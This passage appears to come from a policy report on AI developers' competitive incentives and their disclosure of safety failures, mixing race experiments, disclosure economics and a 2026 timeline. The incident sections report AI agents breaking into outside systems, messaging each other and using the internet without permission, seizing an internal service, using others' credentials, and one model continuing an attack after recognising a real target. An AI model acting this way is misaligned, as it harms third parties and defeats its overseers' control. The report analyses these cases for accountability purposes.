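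Days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says the company did so because, in tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's restraint also followed failures of its own. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but it is unclear how long the delay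 lasted or whether a particular incident prompted it. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together.

The cost of these measures is largely unknown. OpenAI's summer pause was short, and the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shelving the next version probably cost it more, since Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. However, OpenAI could still compete with them by selling GPT-6 Astra.

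OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their decisions to their own incidents and test results, not to a legal order or a rival's restraint. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September, before OpenAI's broader pause. His call may have made that pause easier to announce, but nobody had yet agreed to slow down with OpenAI.

These cases count against the simple claim that competition makes unilateral care impossible. They fit better with models in which a firm's choice depends on its own expected loss from an accident. A company whose agents have just attacked someone has good reason to think another accident would be expensive, and if the loss is large enough, being careful is in its interest whatever rivals do. A pause after an accident is therefore weak evidence of how careful the firm would have been before it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because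 OpenAI gave up a planned release over a test result while its rivals were launching models. But the decision came so soon after several incidents that it is hard to rule out that they influenced it.

### Can one firm's practice become the norm?

A firm that takes more care than its rivals may also lead them to be more careful. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and it was one of the company's original reasons for publishing its policy. It hoped that others would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary standards or shape the law. Rivals might copy a safeguard to protect their reputation, or because the first firm has already done the expensive work of developing it.

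Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed since 2023. Some developers also introduced classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the EU then began to require frontier developers to have frameworks for catastrophic risk.

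It is harder to say how much of this was due to Anthropic's example. The non-profit METR had introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy, as Anthropic acknowledges. Governments were also pressing for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of leading companies promised to publish them as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some of the 11 might have written a framework even if Anthropic had not. Once a law requires such a framework, its spread no longer shows whether firms are copying one another.

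The number of frameworks is also weak evidence of how much safety they add. Publishing a policy is far less of a burden than delaying a model, and the evidence that developers copy one another is strongest for the less burdensome measures. The new version of Anthropic's policy follows the same pattern. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily a delay.

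Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund hope that the new risk reports in version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework will spread, but worry that other companies will use that version as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the reports. Companies can also copy a rival's stronger safety measures. The best recent example is Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, though it has yet to be fulfilled.

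### People in a laboratory race

Company decisions have many causes, so some researchers have turned to experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up human participants as competing developers. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, so players did not know which round would be the last.

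The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points earned along the way. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The three treatments differed only in this maximum.

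Under the game's rules, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each in a race of average length, which is nine rounds. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, about 27 when it is 60% and about 7 when it is 90%. So the players had a collective action problem only in the two riskier treatments. But even with a 90% maximum, a single Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe raises a player's expected score from 59 to about 99, because the player wins the whole prize at a 10% risk.

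Participants often chose Unsafe in every treatment. They chose it 56% of the time on average over the first five rounds, according to a later analysis of the same data. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate measure of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

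The researchers then looked for other patterns in data from 338 participants. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's choices. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. The paper's title refers to this second finding, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the fullest analysis, the effect of position after two Safe choices is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

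Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which more profitable strategies spread. With their standard settings, Unsafe choices fell from 98% to about 2% as the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%. The human players showed no such drop. The simulation came closest to the human results when it included a lot of randomness. The players seem to have paid more attention to each other than to the size of the risk.

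### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models through the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. The share of Unsafe choices over the first five rounds varied enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
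| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Individual humans also ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most models stayed within a narrow range. GPT-5.4-nano's average was within two points of the human average, but its sequences of moves differed from those of the human players. In separate games with three to five players, adding players did not consistently make the models more or less careful, so the results do not help settle the dispute over the number of competitors.

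It is doubtful that these choices were strategic. Pham and colleagues gave detailed comprehension tests to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Relabelling the same game could also change how it played. The study is a useful warning to anyone who wants to simulate an AI race with language models. It provides no evidence about whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would cut safety work, and a model's score in the game does not measure its developer's caution.

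The human experiment shows that people can start taking risks in response to a rival even when they are not especially risk-seeking, which makes the fear behind the clauses on rivals' conduct more plausible. But the participants were individuals playing for points, and they could not harm anyone outside the game. They knew the odds of a setback and saw their rival's last move, whereas a company doesn't know the odds and often can't see what precautions its rivals take. A company's managers also answer to investors, customers and courts, and they can negotiate with competitors or ask for a law.

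Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment can't establish that this would work, because the competition was the same in all three treatments and nobody played without a rival. A version that varied the prize for winning, or let the players make agreements and check on each other, would test this more directly.

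## Why would a developer keep a safety failure to itself?

A developer's rivals and customers often can't see what precautions it takes, because the developer holds most of the evidence. A well-known argument in economics implies that this should not last, because nearly every firm will reveal its results, including bad ones, even if no law requires it.

### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may not lie, but can stay silent or be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. So the seller does best to state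 the true number.

Suppose a standard safety test scores each AI model from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), scores are spread evenly over that range, and customers value a model at the score they expect it to have. If no developer publishes its score, customers expect 0.5 from everyone, so any developer that scored above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, the average among the rest is 0.25, so any developer that scored above 0.25 gains by publishing too. The average among those still silent then drops to 0.125, and so on until only the developers with the very worst scores have no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

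If every developer with a score below some threshold T stays silent, their average score is T/2. A developer just below T would get almost T by publishing and only T/2 by staying silent, so it publishes. The same reasoning applies to any T above 0, so the only stable threshold is T = 0.

Grossman considers unravelling fairly obvious where new sellers can enter freely. His more surprising result is that it also happens with a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. If the argument held for AI, a law requiring disclosure would add little to a law against lying.

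But it depends on strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that anyone can check a seller's claim for free. Buyers can count the oranges in a box, but they can't verify that a product will make them happy. Similarly, "our model refused 970 of the 1,000 requests on this list" is easier to check than "our model is safe." Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can check whether the salesman has reported everything he knows.

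Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts about a product. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a developer ran 200 tests and published its best 20 results, a sceptical reader would learn about the other 180 only that they were no better than the worst one published.

### When disclosure is expensive

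Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a simple version of Verrecchia's model.

Suppose publishing costs c, so a developer with score x keeps x − c if it publishes. If all those below T stay silent, customers value them at T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

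T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

When c is 0.2, developers that scored below 0.4 stay silent, and customers value them at 0.2. A developer that scored 0.35 would keep only 0.15 if it published. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, because even a developer with a perfect score would gain nothing by publishing.

Customers in this model value AI models correctly on average, so developers as a group pay to publish and gain nothing from it. At c = 0.2, 60% of them publish and pay 0.2 each, but the average value customers place on an AI model is still 0.5. Before knowing their scores, developers would prefer to commit to never publishing. This is a reason to be wary of a disclosure standard that the industry writes for itself. As Smith points out, the public may want more disclosure than the firms do, because others can benefit from what a firm reveals.

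*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports a later result by Verrecchia that firms withhold less when their information is more precise, because hiding precise information damages them more. Many AI safety tests are crude, which makes it easier for developers to stay silent about the results.

### When outsiders don't know if there is anything to disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argues that managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business, because outsiders may not know whether a manager has it.

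Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran the safety test, and publishing is free. Developers that didn't run it can't prove that they didn't. Out of 100 developers, 50 are silent because they have no score, and their models would average 0.5. Another 50 × T are silent because they scored below T, and they average T/2. The average for all the silent developers is therefore

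(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T) = (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T).

At the threshold, a developer does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average equals T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers with worse scores stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart from those that never ran the test.

If a developer scored 0.1 for safety and said nothing, customers would assume it had scored 0.41. They would therefore think it safer than a developer that scored 0.3 and published the result on principle.

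A developer can keep a bad result to itself even when outsiders have only a little doubt that it ran the test. If outsiders think there is a probability p that it did not, the developer stays silent when its score is below √p / (1 + √p). That threshold is 0.24 when p is 10% and 0.09 when p is 1%.

Requiring every developer to run the test reduces p to zero. The threshold also falls to zero, so all developers publish even though they are only required to test. This works only if outsiders know the test took place, which a third-party evaluator could confirm without revealing the score. Partial knowledge also helps, since Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received the information.

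Compulsory testing doesn't reduce the cost of disclosure. If publishing costs 0.2 and there is a 50% chance that the developer didn't run the test, the same method gives a threshold of about 0.63. A rule that requires every developer to run the test lowers the threshold to 0.4. To lower it further, the rule would also have to make disclosure cheaper or mandatory.

It doesn't help much with incidents either, since nobody can schedule them. Suppose 10% of developers have a serious incident in a given quarter, and customers value a developer at 1 if it had none and at 0 if it had one. If all the affected developers hide their incidents, customers value everyone at 0.9. A developer with a clean record would gain the other 0.1 by proving it, but it can't easily prove that nothing happened, so unravelling never starts. Evaluators with permanent access, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised,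 might be able to vouch for a clean record. Silence from a developer without such evaluators would then look worse to customers.

More competition does not reliably make firms disclose more. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2005) compares a monopoly with two competing firms when disclosure is costly, and finds that the monopoly can be expected to disclose more. In both cases, firms disclose less than would be best for customers but more than would maximise the combined gains of firms and customers. Neither measure includes effects on bystanders, who bear much of the risk from AI.

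These models may overstate how often developers hide failures. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit for keeping quiet. Many AI incidents also have victims outside the company, who can go public themselves. A developer that expects this has less to gain from hiding the incident.

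### What candour costs an AI developer

People who suffered harm can use a developer's own incident report to argue that it knew about a danger, and officials can use the report to open an investigation. Subscribers suing the leading laboratories over the proposed slowdown have already quoted the laboratories' July statement about competitive pressure to support their case. The statement didn't describe an accident, but company lawyers will have noticed how quickly it appeared in a complaint. Staying silent is also legally risky if the law requires a report or if the concealment is later discovered.

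Customers may also leave for a rival that has kept quiet. A business choosing between a developer that reported three incidents and one that reported none may prefer the second, even if the only difference is that the first monitors its models more closely. A developer that expects this reaction has less reason to publish failures, and perhaps less reason to look for them. This further weakens the market pressure for safety, which Askell and colleagues already consider weak in AI.

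The best public-spirited reason for silence is that a report may help attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a paper on releasing AI models with both defensive and offensive uses, describes an earlier model of how software companies disclose security flaws. In that model, an update protects only the users who install it, while the announcement helps attackers work out the flaw. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers, by contrast, can fix it for all users at once. It can't do this for a model that people have already downloaded, and the same attack may still work on other companies' models.

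However, secrecy may soon protect less than it used to. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that as AI makes it very easy to search for flaws, attackers will find them even if nobody discloses them. Suppose publishing a flaw before it is fixed makes an attack 90% likely. Staying quiet prevents most of the danger if an attack would be only 10% likely without publication. But if attackers with good AI tools would find the flaw 80% of the time anyway, staying quiet achieves little and leaves defenders unprepared. The paper argues that defenders would then have a head start only while they had a newer model than the attackers. This is a reason to tell defenders early, before the public.

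A full explanation of a failure may also reveal trade secrets, such as how the company trains its agents or what its unreleased models can do. Companies in other industries worry about this too. Smith cites studies in which firms redacted contracts in their official filings, and managers on conference calls refused to answer questions about amounts, places and dates. But a company can also claim to be protecting trade secrets when it is hiding poor performance. Smith describes research by Berger and Hann, who argue that managers withheld business units' results partly to protect secrets and partly because their interests conflicted with those of the owners. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a missing page in an incident report, but an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement could.

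### What a report does to rivals

Other developers can learn from an incident report without having the same incident themselves. Suppose five developers have each had a different incident. Publishing a report leaves a developer worse off by 3 and each of the other four better off by 2, because they can avoid the same failure. If all five publish, each gains 8 from the others' reports and loses 3 by publishing its own, for a net gain of 5. But a developer that withholds its own report while the others publish gains the full 8, so each does better by withholding. If all five withhold, none of them learns from the others' incidents.

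A report can also damage the reputation of the whole industry. If outsiders can't tell careful developers from careless ones, one firm's failure lowers their trust in every developer. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett call this shared reputation a "reputation commons". In the example, suppose the loss of trust from each report also harms every rival by 3. The lesson benefits a rival by only 2, so the rival would now prefer that the report not be published.

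How a safety failure affects a developer's rivals depends on its cause. If the developer left a server badly configured, rivals may gain its customers. But if the failure came from a tendency that all large models share, customers may become wary of every model. Rivals have the most to learn from this second kind of failure, though they also have the most reason to want it kept quiet.

Developers could avoid this conflict by sharing reports only with one another. In the example, each rival would get the lesson worth 2 and lose no trust, and the developer with the incident might lose 1 instead of 3 because the incident would get less publicity. To discourage free-riding, they could share reports only with companies that contribute their own, although they would find it hard to tell whether a company that contributed nothing was withholding reports or had had no incidents.

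If developers reported safety failures only to each other, they would spread useful lessons, but the public would not hear about the failures. Customers would not know to switch to a safer developer, and lawmakers would not know there was a problem to address. So when developers say they have solved the collective action problem of disclosure, they may mean only that they share reports among themselves.

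The shared reputation can also encourage openness. A careful developer suffers when the public blames the whole industry, so it has a reason to support a common disclosure rule that would let people compare developers' safety results. A developer with poor results has a reason to oppose such a rule, because it benefits from the other developers' good reputation.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

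So far the information has been about safety. Information about progress, meaning how capable each developer's models are and how soon the next ones will arrive, can have quite different effects.

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team adopts only as much safety as it can without losing its lead. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 or more gives total safety.

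The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with enmity at 0.5, calculated from the model's formulas. The number μ measures how much ability matters in the race.

| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 3% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 10% |

Learning about the rival more than triples the risk at μ = 5 but reduces it at μ = 1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) explain why in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams cutting safety, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. As μ rises, close races become rarer, but races between two weak teams become rarer still.

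Emery-Xu and colleagues then add luck to the model. In the original, the team that performs better always wins, even if its lead is tiny. In their version, a number m controls how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.2, a team wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, discovering that one side is far ahead, which lets both relax, reduces the danger more than discovering that they are level increases it.

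In their historical examples, too, better information could either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had only 4, so better information might have prevented some of the haste. But the Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik that they were behind in a close race, and they sped up their satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't show how often each effect occurs.

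AI development today probably resembles the less decisive races. Several developers sell competing models, the lead changes hands, and those who fall behind stay in business. If so, publishing capabilities is less dangerous than it is in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. That could change if developers came to believe that a small lead at the right moment would decide the race.

Neither model supports hiding safety failures, because the teams learn about each other's capabilities, not each other's precautions. In the assurance game earlier in the report, a firm that learned its rival was careful had a reason to be careful too.

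A safety report can also give rivals useful information. If a developer reports that its model can break into well-defended networks, it warns the public but also tells rivals how far it has got. This information helps rivals most before release, because they can test the model themselves once it is on sale. A developer could still report that an unreleased model had crossed a danger threshold, and describe the safeguards it had added, without disclosing detailed scores or training methods.

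An evaluator trusted by several developers might also tell one of them that its lead was large enough for it to slow down. One of the promises to delay in Anthropic's current policy depends on roughly this kind of evidence. But unravelling applies here too, because if the evaluator spoke up only when the lead was large, a developer that heard nothing would conclude that the race was close and might speed up.

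### What to publish, share in confidence and withhold

Developers should publish which safety tests they ran and the results, in a form that outsiders can compare. When a serious incident happens, they should also disclose it, including whom it harmed and what they have done about it. Customers and lawmakers need this information, and it reveals little that would help an attacker or a rival. It is also the information most likely to hurt a developer that publishes it alone, so the case for a common rule is strongest here.

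A developer should disclose an unfixed flaw, and how to exploit it, in confidence to those who can fix it or protect people from it. These may include rivals whose models have the same weakness. The confidentiality needs a time limit, or developers could use it indefinitely to avoid embarrassment. Evaluators and public authorities should also see the technical causes of a failure, including any trade secrets involved, while rivals may need only the general lesson.

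Developers have good reason to keep some things from the public and their rivals, such as working instructions for a weapon, training methods, and the detailed progress of unreleased models. A serious failure inside the company involving an unreleased model is a harder case, because reporting it may reveal how capable the model is. The developer could immediately give the full account to an evaluator or a public authority, and publish a shorter one, with someone outside the company deciding what to leave out.

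## What have AI developers disclosed, and how soon?

Researchers regularly score what AI developers publish about their models, but the scores show little about how a company behaves when it has a failure to disclose. There was not much evidence on that until 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

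### What companies routinely publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they had made public about their main AI model, from the data and computing power used to build it to its risks and effects on society. The researchers asked each company to report on its own practices. Six, including Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), did not, so the researchers looked for the information themselves.

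The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Most companies published tests of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so most of the earlier improvement seems to have disappeared within a year. Some of the drop may be because the 2025 edition used new criteria and included several companies for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* advises readers to keep the new criteria in mind. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 and left them out in 2025, which the new criteria cannot explain. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's fell by 14 points,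 though it is hard to tell how much of either drop reflects less disclosure.

The index has other weaknesses as a guide to safety. Companies score higher if they put more effort into taking part, and many points are for matters such as energy use and the sources of training data.

Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, not pressures on the whole industry. The gap between scores of 14 and 95 supports this conclusion. However, the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. All five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. At least the largest developers therefore seem to share an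 incentive.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used 37 indicators, which cover safety practices as well as disclosure, and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Eight of the nine developers did better on information sharing than overall.

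Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades depend partly on judgement. The information-sharing grade also depends on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could be very open and still reject that statement. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

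The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies choose to publish and cannot verify it. Google DeepMind got a B− for information sharing in June, although Google's models had broken into three companies in May. The experts had no public record of the break-ins because Google did not confirm them until September.

### Models released before their system cards

Neither index shows whether customers had a model's safety results when they could first use it. In 2025, three leading developers released a model before publishing its system card, or never published one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a similar document, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

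Google called its March release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations may have been sincere, but they depend on definitions that each company can choose for itself. A promise to publish a system card with every major release constrains a company little if the company also decides which releases are major.

### The incidents of 2026

The table lists the main incidents in which a developer's model acted on outside systems without permission. Both delays end at the developer's first public statement.

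| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | Developer's first statement | Days since incident | Days since learning | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 | 1 | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 | 6 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: a website, in a contractor's test | Unknown | 29 July | 4 August | Unknown | 6 | OpenAI |
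| Meta: one company | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown | Unknown | The Information, a news site |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | 18 September | 110–140 | Unknown | Google, after a press inquiry |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 | At least 43 | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Unknown | 9 October | 83 | Unknown | Anthropic |

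The technical report OpenAI published in August gives the Hugging Face dates, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives those for the three organisations. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers Google, Meta and the false police tip, which the police website marked as spam. The best source on the Medicare portal, which published statistics on health spending, is a set of government emails and text messages released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them.

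The table omits undisclosed incidents, and nobody outside the companies can say how many there are. Some incidents may have been disclosed only to the organisations affected. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September that its models might have affected their websites or services. The table also omits attacks on the developers. For example, the start-up Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's business systems and reported it to the company. Anthropic then confirmed the break-in to The Washington Post, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

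Delays were similar in a larger collection of incidents. By 30 October, the AI security company Manifold Security had listed 59 public incidents, all from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the start of an incident to its disclosure was 70 days, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

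The usual delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the slowest disclosures have not happened yet. An incident on 30 September could be on Manifold's list only if someone disclosed it within a month. If a company takes a year to disclose another incident from the same day, that incident will not raise the median until 2027.

### How long it took to notice, and how long to tell

Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its three break-ins, then six days to tell the public. Better monitoring would have shortened the wait far more than a stricter duty to report. In the Medicare case, a reporting duty might have made more difference. The 97 days divide as follows:

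- 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally.
- Another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed the government agency that runs the portal.
- The last 14 days passed between that email and the prime minister's announcement.

(The widely reported figure of 84 days between the breach and the email appears to mix an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email. With both dates in the same time zone, it was 83.)

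OpenAI's email gave the government little information. It went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

The government was slow too. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. During that time, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. OpenAI was responsible for the delay until 10 September, and both were responsible after that.

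On 16 September, OpenAI published a new policy for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the policy puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Waiting while a victim secures its systems is reasonable, but these are the cases outsiders most need to hear about, and the policy leaves the timing largely to OpenAI.

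The one-day delay for Hugging Face is flattering to OpenAI. It counts from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, but there had been signs of trouble for weeks:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff linked it to a cybersecurity test, but advised that the test did not need to stop.
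- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut down the affected copy and told the maker of the software about the flaw the next day.
- On 7 July, cybersecurity tests resumed.

The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

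OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these details about itself. It also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI was careless, so the public has only the company's own account of them.

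Early statements can also make an incident look smaller than it was. In a July update to its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said it was finding a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. Two months later it was notifying dozens of organisations. The company was still investigating, so this is not necessarily evidence of concealment. Developers that have to disclose quickly will get some things wrong, but waiting for certainty may delay disclosure by months.

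Anthropic's announcement was more detailed than most, but the four differences it listed between its incidents and OpenAI's all made Anthropic look better. One was that Anthropic's models had reached the internet through an open connection, while OpenAI's had broken out. Anthropic was also frank about its own models, reporting that Claude Opus 4.7 had continued an attack after recognising that the target was real. It was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts.

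### Did one disclosure lead to the others?

OpenAI's statement of 21 July led to Anthropic's. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to begin searching its own records two days later. It went through 141,006 test runs, found all three break-ins by the next day, and encouraged other developers to search their own records.

Anthropic's search may have led to another discovery at OpenAI. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular, the company that had run the tests, what it had found. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a similar test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack also prompted OpenAI to review its past training, and that OpenAI found the Medicare breach through this review.

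In these cases, one company's disclosure prompted others to look for failures they did not know about. The theory of unravelling applies to firms that already know their results, and it fits Meta and Google poorly. Meta acknowledged its incident after The Information reported it. Google acknowledged its own more than six weeks after Meta, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked. If Irregular told Google and OpenAI at the same time, Google kept quiet for 51 days, but Google may have learned of the incident later.

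Outsiders did much of the disclosing. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI said anything about it. OpenAI says its own security team noticed the suspicious activity, so it might have disclosed the attack even if Hugging Face had not.

In September, the research laboratory Transluce reported that OpenAI's agents had apparently tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. It also reported attempts on a Canadian government site in May and June, which it could not confidently link to OpenAI. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and both organisations published accounts the next day.

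### One contractor, four developers

Irregular ran the tests behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. A mistake in its test set-up left machines connected to the internet when the developers thought they were isolated. Irregular called the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In OpenAI's test and one of Anthropic's, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which suggests the two companies may have used the same exercise.

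This makes it risky to count the incidents as four separate signs that competition has made developers careless. One supplier's mistake may explain most of them. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach did not involve Irregular, so they are better evidence about OpenAI's own precautions.

The developers could still have caught the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before testing, watched the tests as they ran, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If every customer of a shared contractor took that view, any one of them might have found the problem for the others.

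A contractor with several clients is also well placed to spread a warning, and Irregular did warn OpenAI quickly, but it was less open with the public. In early August, it declined to tell Martin whether other clients had suffered similar incidents, and Google did not confirm that it had until six weeks later. A company that depends on AI developers for its business has little reason to publicise their failures without being asked.

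### What disclosure cost

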